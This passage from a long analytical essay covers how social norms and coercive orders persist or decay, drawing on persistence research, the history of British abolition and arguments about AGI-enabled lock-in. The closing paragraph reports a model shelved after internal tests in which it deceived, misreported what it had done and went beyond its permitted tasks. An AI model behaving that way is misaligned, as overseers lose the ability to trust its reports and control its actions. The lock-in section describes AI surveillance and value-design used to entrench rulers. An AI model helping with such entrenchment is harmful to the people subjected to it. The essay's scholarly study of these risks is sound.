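| 50% | 3% | 0.0001% |
| 70% | 17% | 0.08% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% |
| 97% | 86% | 54% |

American slavery ended roughly five generations ago, and 20 generations cover 500 to 600 years. Over such periods, small differences in *r* greatly change the result. Norms decayed at very different rates in the laboratory, so the formula has no standard value for *r*.

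Families alone are unlikely to keep *r* close to 1. Suppose children take half of an attitude from their parents and half from the country as a whole. A difference between two towns then halves every generation. Now suppose children still take half from their parents, but 40% comes from neighbours, teachers and clergy in their own town and 10% from the rest of the country. The towns then keep 90% of their difference each generation.

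A difference can also last because something keeps renewing it. If a gap of 40 points halves in each generation but local conditions add 5 points every time, it shrinks to about 10 points and stays there. After 20 generations, practically none of those 10 points comes from the original event. A researcher who knew only about the event and the present gap could easily attribute the whole gap to the event. When an effect lasts for centuries, we should therefore look for schools, laws, landholdings or interests that have supported it.

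### East Germans after 1990

The division of Germany allows a closer look at the first few decades of this process. East Germans lived under a communist government from 1945 until reunification in 1990, while West Germans did not. *Goodbye Lenin (or Not?)* (Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln, 2007) found that East Germans favoured state intervention more than West Germans did. The working paper had also found that they favoured redistribution more, even after allowing for people's economic interests. The difference was especially large among older people, who had lived under communism for longer. It was shrinking, and Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln calculated that it would disappear within one to two generations.

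That forecast now looks too optimistic. *Good Bye Lenin Revisited* (2023) found that East Germans still wanted more redistribution than West Germans 27 years after reunification, and that their views were converging more slowly than before. The decay formula predicts this slowdown. At an *r* of 50%, a 100-point gap shrinks by 50 points in the first generation and only 25 in the second, and never quite reaches zero. But the slowdown could also mean that *r* itself has risen, for instance because the people who changed their minds easily had already done so.

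Germans born after reunification, who never lived under communism, showed signs of having inherited the difference. They most likely got it from their parents, but they also grew up among neighbours and teachers who had lived in East Germany, and these influences are hard to separate.

NBER's *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences* mentions indoctrination in schools as one possible cause of the original difference. People may also have grown used to generous public services and liked them. In either case, people can want the state to redistribute income without accepting a dictatorship. East Germans had helped bring theirs down in 1989, so the fact that this preference lasted does not show that they had thought their government legitimate or failed to notice its coercion.

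### Hatred over six centuries

When the Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's population in 1348–50, people in many German towns blamed the Jews and massacred them, while other towns spared them. *Persecution Perpetuated* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2012) uses these pogroms as a sign of each town's medieval antisemitism. Towns with medieval pogroms had more violence against Jews in the 1920s and gave the Nazi Party more votes. They also deported more of their Jews after 1933, and their inhabitants attacked more synagogues and sent more letters to the antisemitic newspaper *Der Stürmer*.

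Because a pogrom is a single outburst rather than a lasting arrangement like a coercive order, this study is mainly useful for estimating how long hostility can survive. For half of a difference between towns to remain after 20 generations, *r* would have to be about 97%. Even for a tenth to remain, it would have to be 89%. Parents could hardly pass on hostility that reliably by themselves through six centuries of marriage and migration, so churches, local stories or the towns' economies probably helped.

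Voigtländer and Voth found that hostility toward Jews persisted less in cities with a lot of trade or immigration. This fits the idea that attitudes survive through whole communities. Suppose a town would otherwise keep 90% of its difference from the average in each generation, but newcomers with average views replace a tenth of its people each time. The town then keeps 81% per generation, and after 20 generations about 1.5% of the difference remains instead of 12%. But trade may also have given townspeople a reason to value Jewish merchants, which could have reduced hostility without any newcomers.

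### Slavery and white Southerners

Acharya, Blackwell and Sen applied a similar method to the American South in *The Political Legacy of American Slavery* (2016). They found that white people in counties where slaves made up a large share of the population in 1860 are more likely to call themselves Republicans, oppose affirmative action and express resentment towards black people. An early version of the study used a sample of more than 39,000 white Southerners, according to the politics site Good Authority.

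Acharya and colleagues concluded that present-day racial threat could not explain their results. Racial threat is an existing explanation, which holds that white people become more hostile where many black people live near them. It was a plausible alternative because counties with many slaves in 1860 often have large black populations today, which could produce the same pattern even if attitudes were not passed down between generations.

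Acharya and colleagues argue that the attitudes hardened after emancipation, when white Southerners had political and economic incentives to reinforce racist norms and institutions, and that later generations learned these attitudes locally. This fits Acemoglu and Robinson's account of planters who invested in power after losing their legal control over labour. Segregation laws renewed the attitudes well into the twentieth century, which shortens the time over which families had to pass them on unaided.

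The party result is harder to interpret than racial resentment, which is closer to what the theory is about. Most white Southerners voted Democratic for generations after the Civil War, so families would have had to hand down views on race, rather than party loyalty, that later drew their descendants to the Republicans, and people also become Republicans for other reasons.

All these results concern white Southerners, the dominant group under slavery. If the theory is right, their descendants inherited part of an outlook that once helped to justify slavery. That would not show whether enslaved people thought their position was natural, or whether their descendants came to think so.

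### The Kuba Kingdom

*The Evolution of Culture and Institutions* (Lowes, Nunn and colleagues, 2017) reports that people in Central Africa whose ancestors lived under a strong state were less obedient than their neighbours, though we might expect the opposite. The state was the Kuba Kingdom, which King Shyaam founded in the early seventeenth century. The paper describes it as having an unwritten constitution, courts with juries, a police force, an army and taxes, while the surrounding villages and chieftaincies had much less government.

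Lowes and colleagues found that people from the Kuba Kingdom had weaker norms of rule-following and were more likely to cheat for material gain than people from just outside it. They suggest that parents put less effort into teaching children to follow rules when courts and police will enforce them anyway. Consistent with this, they report that Kuba parents considered it less important to teach such values. German-American parents faced the opposite change when states banned German from schools, and they responded by teaching more at home.

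If this explanation is right, enforcement can replace conviction, and long obedience does not always turn into sincere acceptance, contrary to what La Boétie thought. However, the Kuba state also provided public services and limited its rulers' powers, so it is an imperfect model of a coercive order. In their brief for the Cato Institute, the researchers say only that their findings are consistent with the state crowding out people's internal norms.

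### When neighbours look alike

Most of these studies share a statistical problem. Nearby places tend to resemble each other, so 250 towns may contain far less information than 250 unrelated observations. A researcher who ignores this will be too confident in the result. *The standard errors of persistence* (Kelly, 2019) argued that the problem affects much of the research on persistence. *Understanding Persistence*, Kelly's follow-up covering 25 prominent studies, found that the estimated effects typically fell by more than half after three basic checks for geographical trends.

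Conley and Kelly (2024) show how serious the problem can be with an artificial example. They scattered 250 imaginary towns over a square and gave each town a "historical" and a "modern" value. Neighbouring towns had similar values, but the two sets of values were unrelated. A sound test would give a significant result on about 5% of such maps, but the usual test gave one on 38%. On their figures, the 250 towns provided about as much information about an average as 12 independent towns would.

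They then re-examined one leading result from each of 30 published studies. They added controls for broad geographical patterns and grouped the observations into a few large regions, usually four, so that neighbours no longer counted as separate pieces of evidence. Only 2 of the 30 results remained significant at the 5% level. Three of the 30 studies are described above, and the table gives their p-values. They list one only as "Acharya, Slavery", which is presumably the study of Southern counties.

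| Result | Original method | With a simple geographical trend | With both corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mita* and household consumption | 0.1% | 32% | 19% |
| Slavery and white Southern attitudes | 1.3% | 1.3% | 20% |
| Medieval pogroms and the Nazi vote | 1.2% | 1.2% | 7% |

Conley and Kelly stress that an insignificant result does not show that an effect is absent. With four regions, an estimate has to be 3.2 times its standard error to count as significant in their test, instead of the usual 2 or so, and many real effects would fall short of that. Their results also contain weak evidence that some of the effects are real. If history had no effect in any of the 30 cases, about half the p-values should be above 50%, but only 5 are. The evidence is weak because journals published these studies partly for their striking results, and studies selected that way would tend to have low p-values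 anyway.

They also tested only one result from each study. For Peru, they chose household consumption, which Dell had already found imprecise under her most flexible controls. They did not test the stunting figures, which come from many more districts, or the number of haciendas in 1689, where the difference was very large. Dell's evidence that the two sides paid similar taxes before the *mita* still supports her explanation, although it cannot make a modern estimate more precise. The effect on children's growth is therefore more credible than the 25% gap in consumption.

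Acharya and colleagues have since defended their findings on the American South in a book, *Deep Roots* (2018), and a later article. They use several methods to separate slavery's influence from other causes, along with falsification tests, which check for effects where there should be none if the theory is right. These methods can rule out rival explanations, but they do not by themselves correct for counting similar neighbours as independent evidence. In a second re-analysis, Conley and Kelly estimated the effect separately within four regions, and for the Southern study the average of the four estimates was almost exactly zero. The pogrom study came closest to holding up in the first re-analysis, but its p-value rose to 32% in the second.

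The Kuba and East German studies were not among the 30. Each compares people across a single border, so an older difference between the two sides could mislead researchers there too. The East German study is partly protected because it also compares age groups and follows people over time. If East Germans had always wanted more from the state, it would be hard to explain why those who had lived longest under communism differed most from West Germans, or why the gap began to close once communism ended. These patterns are good evidence for effects that last a generation or two. Coercive orders may also have effects that last for centuries, but it is much harder to rule out geography as the cause of such long-lasting differences.

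## How accepted orders come to be seen and ended

In 1780, Britain had no organisation campaigning against the slave trade. Parliament banned the trade in 1807, and in 1833 it passed an act to end slavery in most of the empire. Historians still argue about why such an old and profitable order ended.

### What Britons knew and did nothing about

Most eighteenth-century Britons who thought about the slave trade assumed that nobody could change it, though they did not necessarily approve of it, according to Wyman-McCarthy in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown says in *Making Sense of Moral Change* that people who learned about the trade were often horrified and then went on as before. He thinks anyone could see both that treating a person as a thing was wrong and that everyone did it. Bernard Williams described the Greeks in much the same way.

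Distance made it easier for Britons to do nothing about slavery. Few ever saw a plantation, and they spoke of the colonies as lying "beyond the line", where ordinary moral standards were looser. Brown also describes a "conspiracy of silence" in which no political faction had a reason to bring slavery up, because it benefited everyone in the empire except the people it enslaved.

Enslaved people ran away and rebelled, but even they did not always object to slavery in general. Brown told the podcast 80,000 Hours about slave-trading princes from what is now Nigeria who were themselves captured and shipped to the Americas. They eventually reached England, returned home and went back to trading slaves, apparently believing that slavery was wrong only for princes.

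### How slavery became somebody's fault

The Society of Friends, or Quakers, was the first community to question slavery consistently. It was a Protestant group with no priesthood that could silence dissenters, who argued that slavery depended on violence, which Quakers rejected, and produced wealth, which they distrusted. The dissenters won the argument in Pennsylvania, where slaves were a small part of the population and did much the same work as poor white people. In Barbados, where the whole economy depended on slavery, Quakers quickly silenced similar critics. By the 1770s, the Quakers of Philadelphia were telling members to give up their slaves or leave. They wanted to restore their own religious discipline and at first had little interest in changing anybody else.

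The quarrel that led to the American Revolution gave antislavery arguments a wider audience. Colonists claimed natural rights against Parliament. British writers replied that slaveholders had no right to talk about liberty, and the colonists answered that America would have no slaves if British ships had not brought them. Neither side proposed to free anyone, but Brown argues that by blaming each other they began to treat slavery as a choice, and that opposing it could now earn a person respect. Anthony Benezet, a Quaker in Philadelphia, took the opportunity to send pamphlets around the colonies and Britain, in which he asked why natural rights did not extend to Africans.

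Opposing slavery also demanded little of most Britons. People in Nottingham who signed petitions against the slave trade, for example, had no slaves to give up. In 1772, the court in James Somerset's case had ruled that a master could not force a slave to leave England, and many people took this to mean that English law did not recognise slavery.

In 1787, twelve men, nine of them Quakers, founded a society in London to abolish the slave trade. Its most committed member, Thomas Clarkson, made the campaign his life's work. The society circulated a diagram of the slave ship *Brookes* with 454 people packed into the hold, which Clarkson said made "an instantaneous impression of horror upon all who saw it". Hundreds of thousands of people signed petitions, and many stopped buying sugar. Ottobah Cugoano and Olaudah Equiano, who had both been slaves, published books against slavery. But Brown notes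 that the white campaigners hardly ever asked enslaved people what they wanted, and that nearly all expected the freed slaves to keep working.

Brown thinks the American Revolution made this movement possible but did not cause it. His account explains the timing well, because critics had called slavery unnatural for centuries without starting a national campaign. The account is hard to test because the Revolution happened only once.

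### Profits, ministries and revolts

Eric Williams, a historian who later became the first prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago, had a less flattering explanation. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), he argued that slavery had helped finance British industry, and that Britain abandoned it once the West Indian colonies became less profitable and free-market ideas took hold. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the colonies were still thriving when Parliament banned the slave trade.

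The philosopher William MacAskill sides with Drescher in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) and estimates what abolition cost Britain. After slavery ended, the price of sugar in British shops rose by about half, which cost consumers £21 million over seven years. The government also paid slaveholders £20 million in compensation, about 40% of its annual spending. Britain would probably not have accepted these costs just to get out of a failing business. Most specialists now reject the claim that falling profits caused abolition, though Wyman-McCarthy says the part of the theory about free-market ideas has held up better.

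Slavery was also expanding elsewhere. Jacobin's *Slavery, Capitalism, and the Politics of Abolition* (2024) describes what the historian Robin Blackburn calls a "second slavery", which developed in the United States, Brazil and Cuba after the revolution in Haiti and was "more autonomous, more durable" than the old one. In Brazil, according to The Nation (2024), Blackburn thinks the plantation system took off only with the coffee boom of the mid-nineteenth century. Brown knows of no slaveholders in the Americas who gave up slavery because it had become unprofitable. But that is weaker evidence against Eric Williams than it seems, since his theory was about the interests of British industrialists, who might have wanted slavery to end while planters were still profiting from it.

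Parliament eventually acted, partly because of political changes that had nothing to do with slavery. William Pitt's death in 1806 brought in a ministry that lasted only about a year and agreed on little except ending the slave trade. The Reform Act of 1832 widened the franchise and weakened the slaveholders' allies in the House of Commons.

Enslaved people also forced change through revolt, as they did in 1791 in Saint-Domingue, France's richest colony. Two years later, French officials declared the colony's slaves free, largely because they needed soldiers against Britain and Spain. In 1794 the government in Paris extended this to all its colonies, including Guadeloupe. Napoleon moved to restore slavery in 1802. His army succeeded in Guadeloupe, where slavery then lasted until 1848. In Saint-Domingue, former slaves defeated the army and kept their freedom, and the colony became independent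 as Haiti.

The British campaign began four years before the revolt in Haiti, so the revolt cannot explain why it started. The revolt may even have hurt the cause in the 1790s, since the French Revolution produced a conservative backlash in Britain and people came to associate abolition with violence. But a rebellion in Jamaica in 1831–32 helped convince members of Parliament that slavery endangered the colonies. So Brown's account seems to best explain how the British movement started, while elections and the Jamaican rebellion explain more about why slavery ended in the 1830s and not a generation later.

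### Might slavery have lasted until today?

MacAskill uses this history to argue that moral change is less certain than it looks in retrospect. In his view, economics did not make slavery's end inevitable, and neither did liberal principles, since societies can live with inconsistencies for a very long time. The United States, for example, conscripted men to fight in Vietnam and still makes prisoners work for about a dollar an hour. The campaign could also have failed at several points. In 1824, one of its leaders, Fowell Buxton, reportedly would have been satisfied if slavery had ended within 70 years. MacAskill concludes that without the abolitionists, legal slavery might be widespread today. He hedges this claim, and *Reclaiming Moral Capital* quotes him as calling abolition "at least arguably" contingent, meaning that it might not have happened.

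Nineteenth-century writers were often sure that slavery had to end, even though the idea of natural rights had already coexisted with it for centuries. Schmon's *Abolition* recounts that Hegel thought modern people had become conscious that all human beings are free, and that Tocqueville could not imagine people who were equal in every other way staying unequal in one.

Brown, on whom MacAskill relies, only partly agrees with him. Brown thinks the most unlikely step was the appearance of a movement against slavery. Once there was one, every generation fought over slavery again, and abolition became much more probable. He believes slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century.

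One argument that abolition was contingent is that a lasting effort to ban slavery began only once in history, which 80,000 Hours calls "a big clue". Whether it began only once depends on what counts as a separate effort.

| Challenge to slavery | What its supporters wanted | Connection with the British campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Bartolomé de las Casas at the Spanish court, mid-sixteenth century | An end to the enslavement of Native Americans | None |
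| Islamic revivals in West Africa | An end to the sale of Muslims to Christians | None |
| Quakers and northern American states, 1770s and 1780s | An end to slavery in their own communities | Close, through Quaker networks |
| French abolitionist society, 1788 | An end to the slave trade | Close, since its founder had met Clarkson in London |
| Revolution in Saint-Domingue, 1791–1804 | Freedom for the colony's slaves | Little |

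Las Casas and the West African revivals objected to enslaving particular people, not to slavery everywhere. The northern states are a harder case because Vermont's constitution banned adult slavery in 1777 and Pennsylvania began gradual abolition in 1780, both before the London society existed. According to a review of Patrick Rael's *Eighty-Eight Years*, historians of the United States in the 1990s generally treated American abolition as home-grown. Manisha Sinha, in the history of abolitionism that Bunk reviews, identifies two waves over 300 years. Brown's claim that no country abolished slavery independently of British example or force is also hard to reconcile with Haiti. The premise therefore holds only in a modest form. One connected set of campaigns opposed slavery in general on both sides of the Atlantic, and at least one successful revolution took place largely outside it.

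Even in that form, the premise is little help in estimating how long slavery would have lasted. If such movements start at random at a steady rate, one movement in the roughly 4,000 years of slaveholding before 1787 suggests an average wait of 4,000 years. If we count only the last century of that period, when some countries had newspapers, elected assemblies and a large reading public, the estimate falls to 100 years. One event is so little evidence that, even for the shorter period, the usual 95% range for the average wait runs from about 18 years to about 4,000. The years since 1787 add little evidence, because once the British campaign had spread, any later movement would have known about it.

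Plant (2023), in *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, finds it hard to believe that abolition would never have happened. He guesses that the abolitionists brought it forward by decades, because in other movements, such as those for women's rights and animal rights, many people seem to have had the same ideas at about the same time. But Brown says that the nineteenth-century women's movement came directly out of the campaign against slavery. If so, the women's movement is not evidence of what would have happened without that campaign.

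The journalist Kelsey Piper, in a review also titled *What We Owe The Future*, thinks slavery could easily have lasted decades or even centuries longer. Although she points out that this is far short of the million-year effects MacAskill is interested in, it would have been long enough for several more generations to be born into slavery.

In *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, Schliesser (2022) objects that MacAskill does not mention Toussaint Louverture, who led the revolution in Saint-Domingue, or Abraham Lincoln, and writes as if moral persuasion ended slavery without war or politics. MacAskill explains his focus by saying that slaves' resistance needs no special explanation, whereas it is surprising that people who benefited from slavery attacked it. That is a good reason to begin with the Quakers, but it does not justify leaving out war when asking how long slavery would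 have lasted, since about four million people in the United States became free through a civil war.

### How many people it takes

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Damon Centola, Joshua Becker and colleagues tested how large a committed minority must be to overturn a convention. They set up ten online groups of 20 to 30 people. In each round, members were paired and shown a picture of a face, and each proposed a name for it without seeing the other's choice. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they did not, then changed partners. Eventually everyone in a group used the same name. The researchers then added confederates who insisted on a different one. The old name survived when confederates made up less than about a quarter of the group, but most of the other members switched once the confederates reached that share.

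A quarter of a group can prevail over the rest. Suppose each person remembers their last 12 partners and uses whichever name most of them used. If dissenters make up 15% of the group, the chance that at least seven of a person's last 12 partners were dissenters is about 1 in 1,500. If they make up 25%, it is about 1 in 70. Each person who switches makes others more likely to switch.

In the researchers' own model, the threshold changed with how much people remembered, so a quarter is not a general rule. The experiment resembles the end of footbinding more than the end of slavery, because nobody in it profited from the old name or had the power to enforce it. Slaves in Saint-Domingue were nearly nine-tenths of the population by 1791, but they still had to defeat armies to end slavery there. British opinion had probably passed any such threshold long before 1833. Brown says the public was more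 united against slavery than on any other issue, yet the slaveholders' allies in Parliament blocked emancipation for decades.

### Recognising an order from inside

Many Britons in 1750 would have mistakenly called their country decent and civilised. Evan Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, argues that people today are probably making the same kind of mistake. He thinks people can unknowingly take part in a moral catastrophe, which he defines as serious, large-scale wrongdoing for which many members of a society share responsibility.

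His first argument is inductive. Nearly every society has done terrible things that its members thought acceptable. The Romans prided themselves on abolishing human sacrifice while they kept slaves and crucified people. Every generation has believed its values were right, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if the present one were the first to be correct.

This argument relies on our own values to identify the errors of the past, so it works only if those values are mostly right. If societies do correct their mistakes over time, ours should have fewer left than Rome had. Evan Williams accepts that there has been progress, but replies that we don't know how much further there is to go.

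His second argument does not rely on history. Suppose someone is 95% confident in each of 15 judgments, for example that their society's prisons are not a moral catastrophe and that its treatment of the world's poor is not one either. If the judgments are independent, the chance that all of them are right is 0.95^15, or about 46%.

The result depends heavily on whether the 15 judgments are independent. If they all rested on one assumption, and so were either all right or all wrong, the chance of having made no mistake would be 95%. If at most one of them could be wrong, it would be 25%. Evan Williams points out that many possible mistakes exclude each other, since a country cannot punish the same criminals both too harshly and too leniently. This lowers the chance of having made no mistake. But people also learn most of their moral views from the same parents, schools and neighbours, which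 raises that chance.

We can't tell from either argument what the catastrophe is. Evan Williams therefore recommends that a society put more effort into finding its moral mistakes, and that it save resources and stay flexible so it can change quickly when it finds one.

*What will future generations condemn us for?* (Green, 2010) quotes a *Washington Post* article in which the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah proposed three signs that later generations will condemn a practice. First, people have already heard the arguments against it. Second, its defenders appeal to tradition, human nature or necessity instead of offering moral reasons. Third, its supporters avoid learning things that would force them to face their part in it, as British sugar buyers did. His candidates for future condemnation were prisons, the institutional care of old people, industrial meat production and damage to the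 environment.

These signs fit British slavery well, but they are less reliable elsewhere. Slaveholders in the American South argued on moral grounds that slavery was good for the enslaved, so judged by the second sign, Southern slavery would have looked fairly safe in 1850. The signs can also raise a false alarm. By 1900, American drinkers had heard the case against alcohol many times, defended drinking as customary and natural, and preferred not to think about the families it ruined. The country banned alcohol in 1920 but repealed the ban 13 years later, and few people now condemn an earlier generation for drinking.

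Industrial meat production shows the signs at least as clearly as drinking did. The arguments against it have been widely known since Peter Singer published *Animal Liberation* in 1975. Appiah, quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *Future Shame*, says that people who eat factory-farmed bacon or chicken rarely offer a moral justification. Brown, who eats a lot of meat, calls his habit ethically indefensible and attributes it to taste, weakness and the fact that many other people do it. Shoppers see little of how the animals live, and several American states have made secret filming on farms an offence, although courts have struck down some of these laws. Americans kill about 100 million pigs a year. Evan Williams observes that if a pig is even a hundredth as conscious as a person, and if the wrong of killing depends on consciousness, this is equivalent to killing a million people.

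Defenders of meat can reply that the hundredth is a guess, and that a figure of one in 100,000 would give 1,000 deaths. Some philosophers also make the moral argument that only beings capable of recognising duties can have rights. Others say that an animal with a decent life gains from having been raised for food, and cheap meat matters to poor families. Vegetarians have had an organised society in Britain since 1847 and are still a small minority, while British abolitionists won in about 50 years. But that comparison shouldn't reassure defenders of meat very much, because critics of slavery had been making their case for centuries before anyone organised a campaign.

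Most of these replies defend eating animals better than they defend factory farming. The argument about decent lives, for instance, does not apply to a hen kept in a cage too small for her to spread her wings. The European Union banned such cages from 2012, and its citizens went on eating eggs and chicken. If later generations do condemn present practice, they may well object to how farmers kept the animals rather than to people eating them.

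They could also be mistaken. Virginia's seventh-grade textbook of 1957 described slavery more favorably than Thomas Jefferson, who owned hundreds of slaves, had in his published writing of the 1780s.

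## Which causes of decay advanced AI could remove

No slaveholder could decide what his great-grandchildren would think of slavery. Some writers argue that advanced AI could let rulers decide what later generations believe. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) gives the most detailed version of this argument. It assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person, and argues that past states broke down for reasons that AGI could remove.

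| What has worn orders down | How AI might remove it | What the AI would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Rulers die and their successors change course | An AI with the ruler's goals stays in charge, or medicine stops ageing | Keep the same goals indefinitely |
| Children do not copy their parents' values exactly | Rulers or parents choose the values of new beings | Hold exactly the values its makers chose, or help them control how a human brain develops |
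| Soldiers, police and workers may refuse | Machines do their work | Perform every essential job and always obey |
| Hidden dissent can surface | Constant surveillance finds dissenters early | Understand what millions of people say and do |
| Rivals invade or set a tempting example | One power dominates the world, or defence becomes much easier than attack | Give one side a lasting lead, or make territory nearly impossible to conquer |

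La Boétie thought a tyrant would fall as soon as his subjects stopped lending him their eyes and hands. A ruler whose soldiers, police and workers are machines doesn't need his subjects' help. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* points out that large undertakings have always needed many people who were at least willing to take part. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak. If AI did all such work, strikes would have no effect. Crowds would matter less too. In Kuran's ten-person example, each new protester made it safer for the next to join, but that stops being true if the police can deal with ten people as easily as one.

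### Caplan on succession

The economist Bryan Caplan made an earlier version of this argument in a 2008 chapter, *The totalitarian threat*. In his summary, *What the Future Holds* (Bet On It), he notes that the main totalitarian regimes did not last long. Hitler's ended in military defeat after less than 13 years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese live fairly normal lives after Mao died. Caplan asks whether such regimes were bound to be brief or were just unlucky.

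He thinks their survival depends mainly on succession. If they cut future leaders off from freer countries, they fall behind, but leaders who learn about those countries may lose faith in their own. He fears any technology that solves this problem, and any move towards world government, which would leave no freer country to compare with. According to Econlib (2008), he saw a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least a thousand more. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1%, using a calculation it calls highly simplified. Both figures are guesses, since there has never been a world government.

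The history is also more complicated than Caplan's summary. Another Econlib discussion argues that Soviet leaders lost confidence mainly because Khrushchev denounced Stalin's crimes and let former prisoners back into the Party, and that knowledge of the West was a minor factor. New leaders can also tighten control rather than relax it. In Democracy Paradox's *Minxin Pei Warns China Has Descended into Totalitarianism* (2026), Pei argues that China, one of Caplan's main examples of a regime that softened, is now closer to totalitarianism than to authoritarianism.

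It is also unclear how much longer rulers would last if they did not age. Finnveden and colleagues cite a then unpublished analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer, presumably because most lose power in some other way before they die of old age. But Stalin and Mao died in office, so Caplan could be right about regimes like theirs even if Sandberg is right about dictators in general.

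### How goals could outlast their makers

Finnveden and colleagues define lock-in as a large drop in what was notable uncertainty about how some feature of the long-run future will turn out. After lock-in, far fewer possibilities have more than a trivial probability. Human extinction would be a lock-in event on this definition, and so would a war that left every powerful actor with the same ideology and almost no chance of ever abandoning it.

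The philosopher Toby Ord called something locked in when it is almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues avoid this definition because a ruler may be able to change a law but certain never to want to. They admit that their own definition has the drawback of treating a tyrant's whim the same as the settled view of a society that has thought carefully and would still listen to objections.

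The proposed mechanism begins with storing a goal. A written constitution preserves words, but once its authors die, they can't explain how it applies to new situations. An institution with AGI could store a whole mind that had discussed difficult cases with the founders at length, and run it whenever a new question arose.

The institution then makes copies. Suppose it has three copies of some data, each with an independent 1% chance of damage. The chance that at least two are damaged is about 0.03%, so using the version that most copies agree on removes most errors. With five copies, the chance that most are damaged is about 0.001%. If the copies are in different parts of the world, no single earthquake or fire can destroy them all.

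The AIs that run the country have to learn, and learning may change what they want, even if the original mind is stored perfectly. The institution therefore keeps checking them against the original, and it can often reset them to an earlier state. Before an important decision, it can start several fresh copies of the stored mind, describe the situation to each in a different way and compare their answers.

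These checks would prevent the kind of decay that Jacobs and Campbell found in their dark-room experiment, where small errors added up because nobody could go back and ask the first group. Even if each generation passed on 99.9% of a value, only about 37% would be left after 1,000 generations. Checking every generation against the original keeps these losses from accumulating.

Finally, loyal AIs enforce the goals. In the extreme case, one AI would watch each person. In 2022, Finnveden and colleagues estimated that computing power that probably matched or exceeded a human brain's could be rented for about $10 an hour. Watching one person would then cost about $88,000 a year. Computing had been getting cheaper by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade, and at that rate the yearly cost would fall to between about $300 and $15,000 after ten years. Finnveden and colleagues doubt that a dominant regime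 would have to go this far, since it might only need to stop people from building powerful weapons or settling in space beyond its reach.

Finnveden and colleagues claim only that all this is feasible, and only for an institution that already dominates the world militarily and economically. They are confident that such an institution could store and copy its goals, but less sure that AIs would stay loyal to those goals. A regime that feared drift could forbid philosophy or halt technological progress, so that its AIs rarely faced questions the founders had not considered. Finnveden and colleagues think a civilisation willing to stagnate like this could stay stable on Earth for millions of years.

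### A Stalin who copies himself

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill imagines that Stalin could have uploaded his mind to a computer in the 1950s, or trained an AGI to imitate him closely. He could then have lived indefinitely and filled the Politburo, police and army with copies of himself. MacAskill thinks such a regime could last indefinitely if no outsider interfered.

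Stalin may be a poor choice of person to copy. Finnveden and colleagues warn that people's goals are partly about themselves, so copies of one person may come into conflict. A copy of Stalin that wanted to rule would presumably not accept another copy ruling instead, and the original was quick to suspect his colleagues. Finnveden and colleagues expect that AI designed from the start to serve a shared goal would be more stable than copies of a human mind.

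MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI taking power from people. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. Suppose the future will be worth either 0 or 100, with equal chances, which gives a variance of 2,500. Events this century could remove a third of it by moving the chance of the good outcome from 50% to either 79% or 21%. That would matter a great deal, but much would still be undecided. The estimate is his own judgment and is not derived from a model.

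### Subjects designed to approve

MacAskill thinks the population of a dictatorship after AGI is "much more likely" to endorse its ruler than to secretly dislike the regime, which is what he says most people picture. The population would endorse the ruler because someone would have designed its members to. Most new beings would probably be AIs whose makers choose their preferences, and parents or governments might eventually choose the preferences of human children too. A ruler who knew for certain that nobody would rebel would not need to watch anyone.

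The claim is easier to accept for AIs than for people. Suppose a country has 99 AI citizens for every human, and all the AIs endorse the ruler while all the humans detest him. He has 99% approval, but the humans still live under a familiar coercive order. To make them endorse it, he would need precise control over how human brains develop, which is a much more speculative technology. People already alive would also remember another life, as the first captives in Virginia did, so the regime would have to begin with persuasion or force.

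Caplan described a cruder method in his chapter, in a passage he reproduces in *Genetic Engineering Is Reproductive Freedom* on Bet On It. A totalitarian party could use genetic tests to exclude people inclined to think critically, or the state could breed loyal citizens and raise them in orphanages. He was mainly concerned with who would become leader. If one potential leader in ten is a secret sceptic, the chance that at least one of ten successive leaders is a sceptic is 65%. If screening reduces the share to one in fifty, that chance falls to 18%, but over 50 successions it rises to 64%. Screening that misses a few sceptics therefore only delays a reformer. MacAskill's version assumes exact control over what a mind values, which would remove the remaining chance.

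Caplan expects parents who design their children to preserve variety, because parents want different things for their children, whereas a government could use the same technology to produce conformity. MacAskill is less reassured about parents. He suggests that moral progress may depend on new generations forming their own views. If so, a society could stop it without a dictator by giving its children the accepted morality of the day. For example, slaveholding parents in classical Athens would probably not have chosen to have children who doubted slavery.

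A ruler would also need a reason to do this. If automated police make rebellion hopeless, his subjects' approval makes him no safer, and 80,000 Hours suggests that a completely secure ruler would have less reason to repress them at all. This counts against MacAskill's "much more likely", but Caplan's chapter offers a possible motive. According to its abstract, totalitarian governments needed only a small part of their brutality to keep power and used brutality mainly to turn ordinary people into willing servants, so rulers like that would want believers even if they did not need them to stay in power.

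If citizens were successfully designed to approve of the social order, an anonymous survey would find no hidden opposition. Lukes's test is to consider what people would think if they were free of the power over them. It would have no clear answer here, because a being whose maker chose its values has no earlier outlook to go back to. But the order need not be invisible to designed citizens, who might know exactly who chose their values and approve of that too.

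### Whether AI keeps the goals it is given

The whole argument depends on solving alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking back. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had also become better at completing complex tasks.

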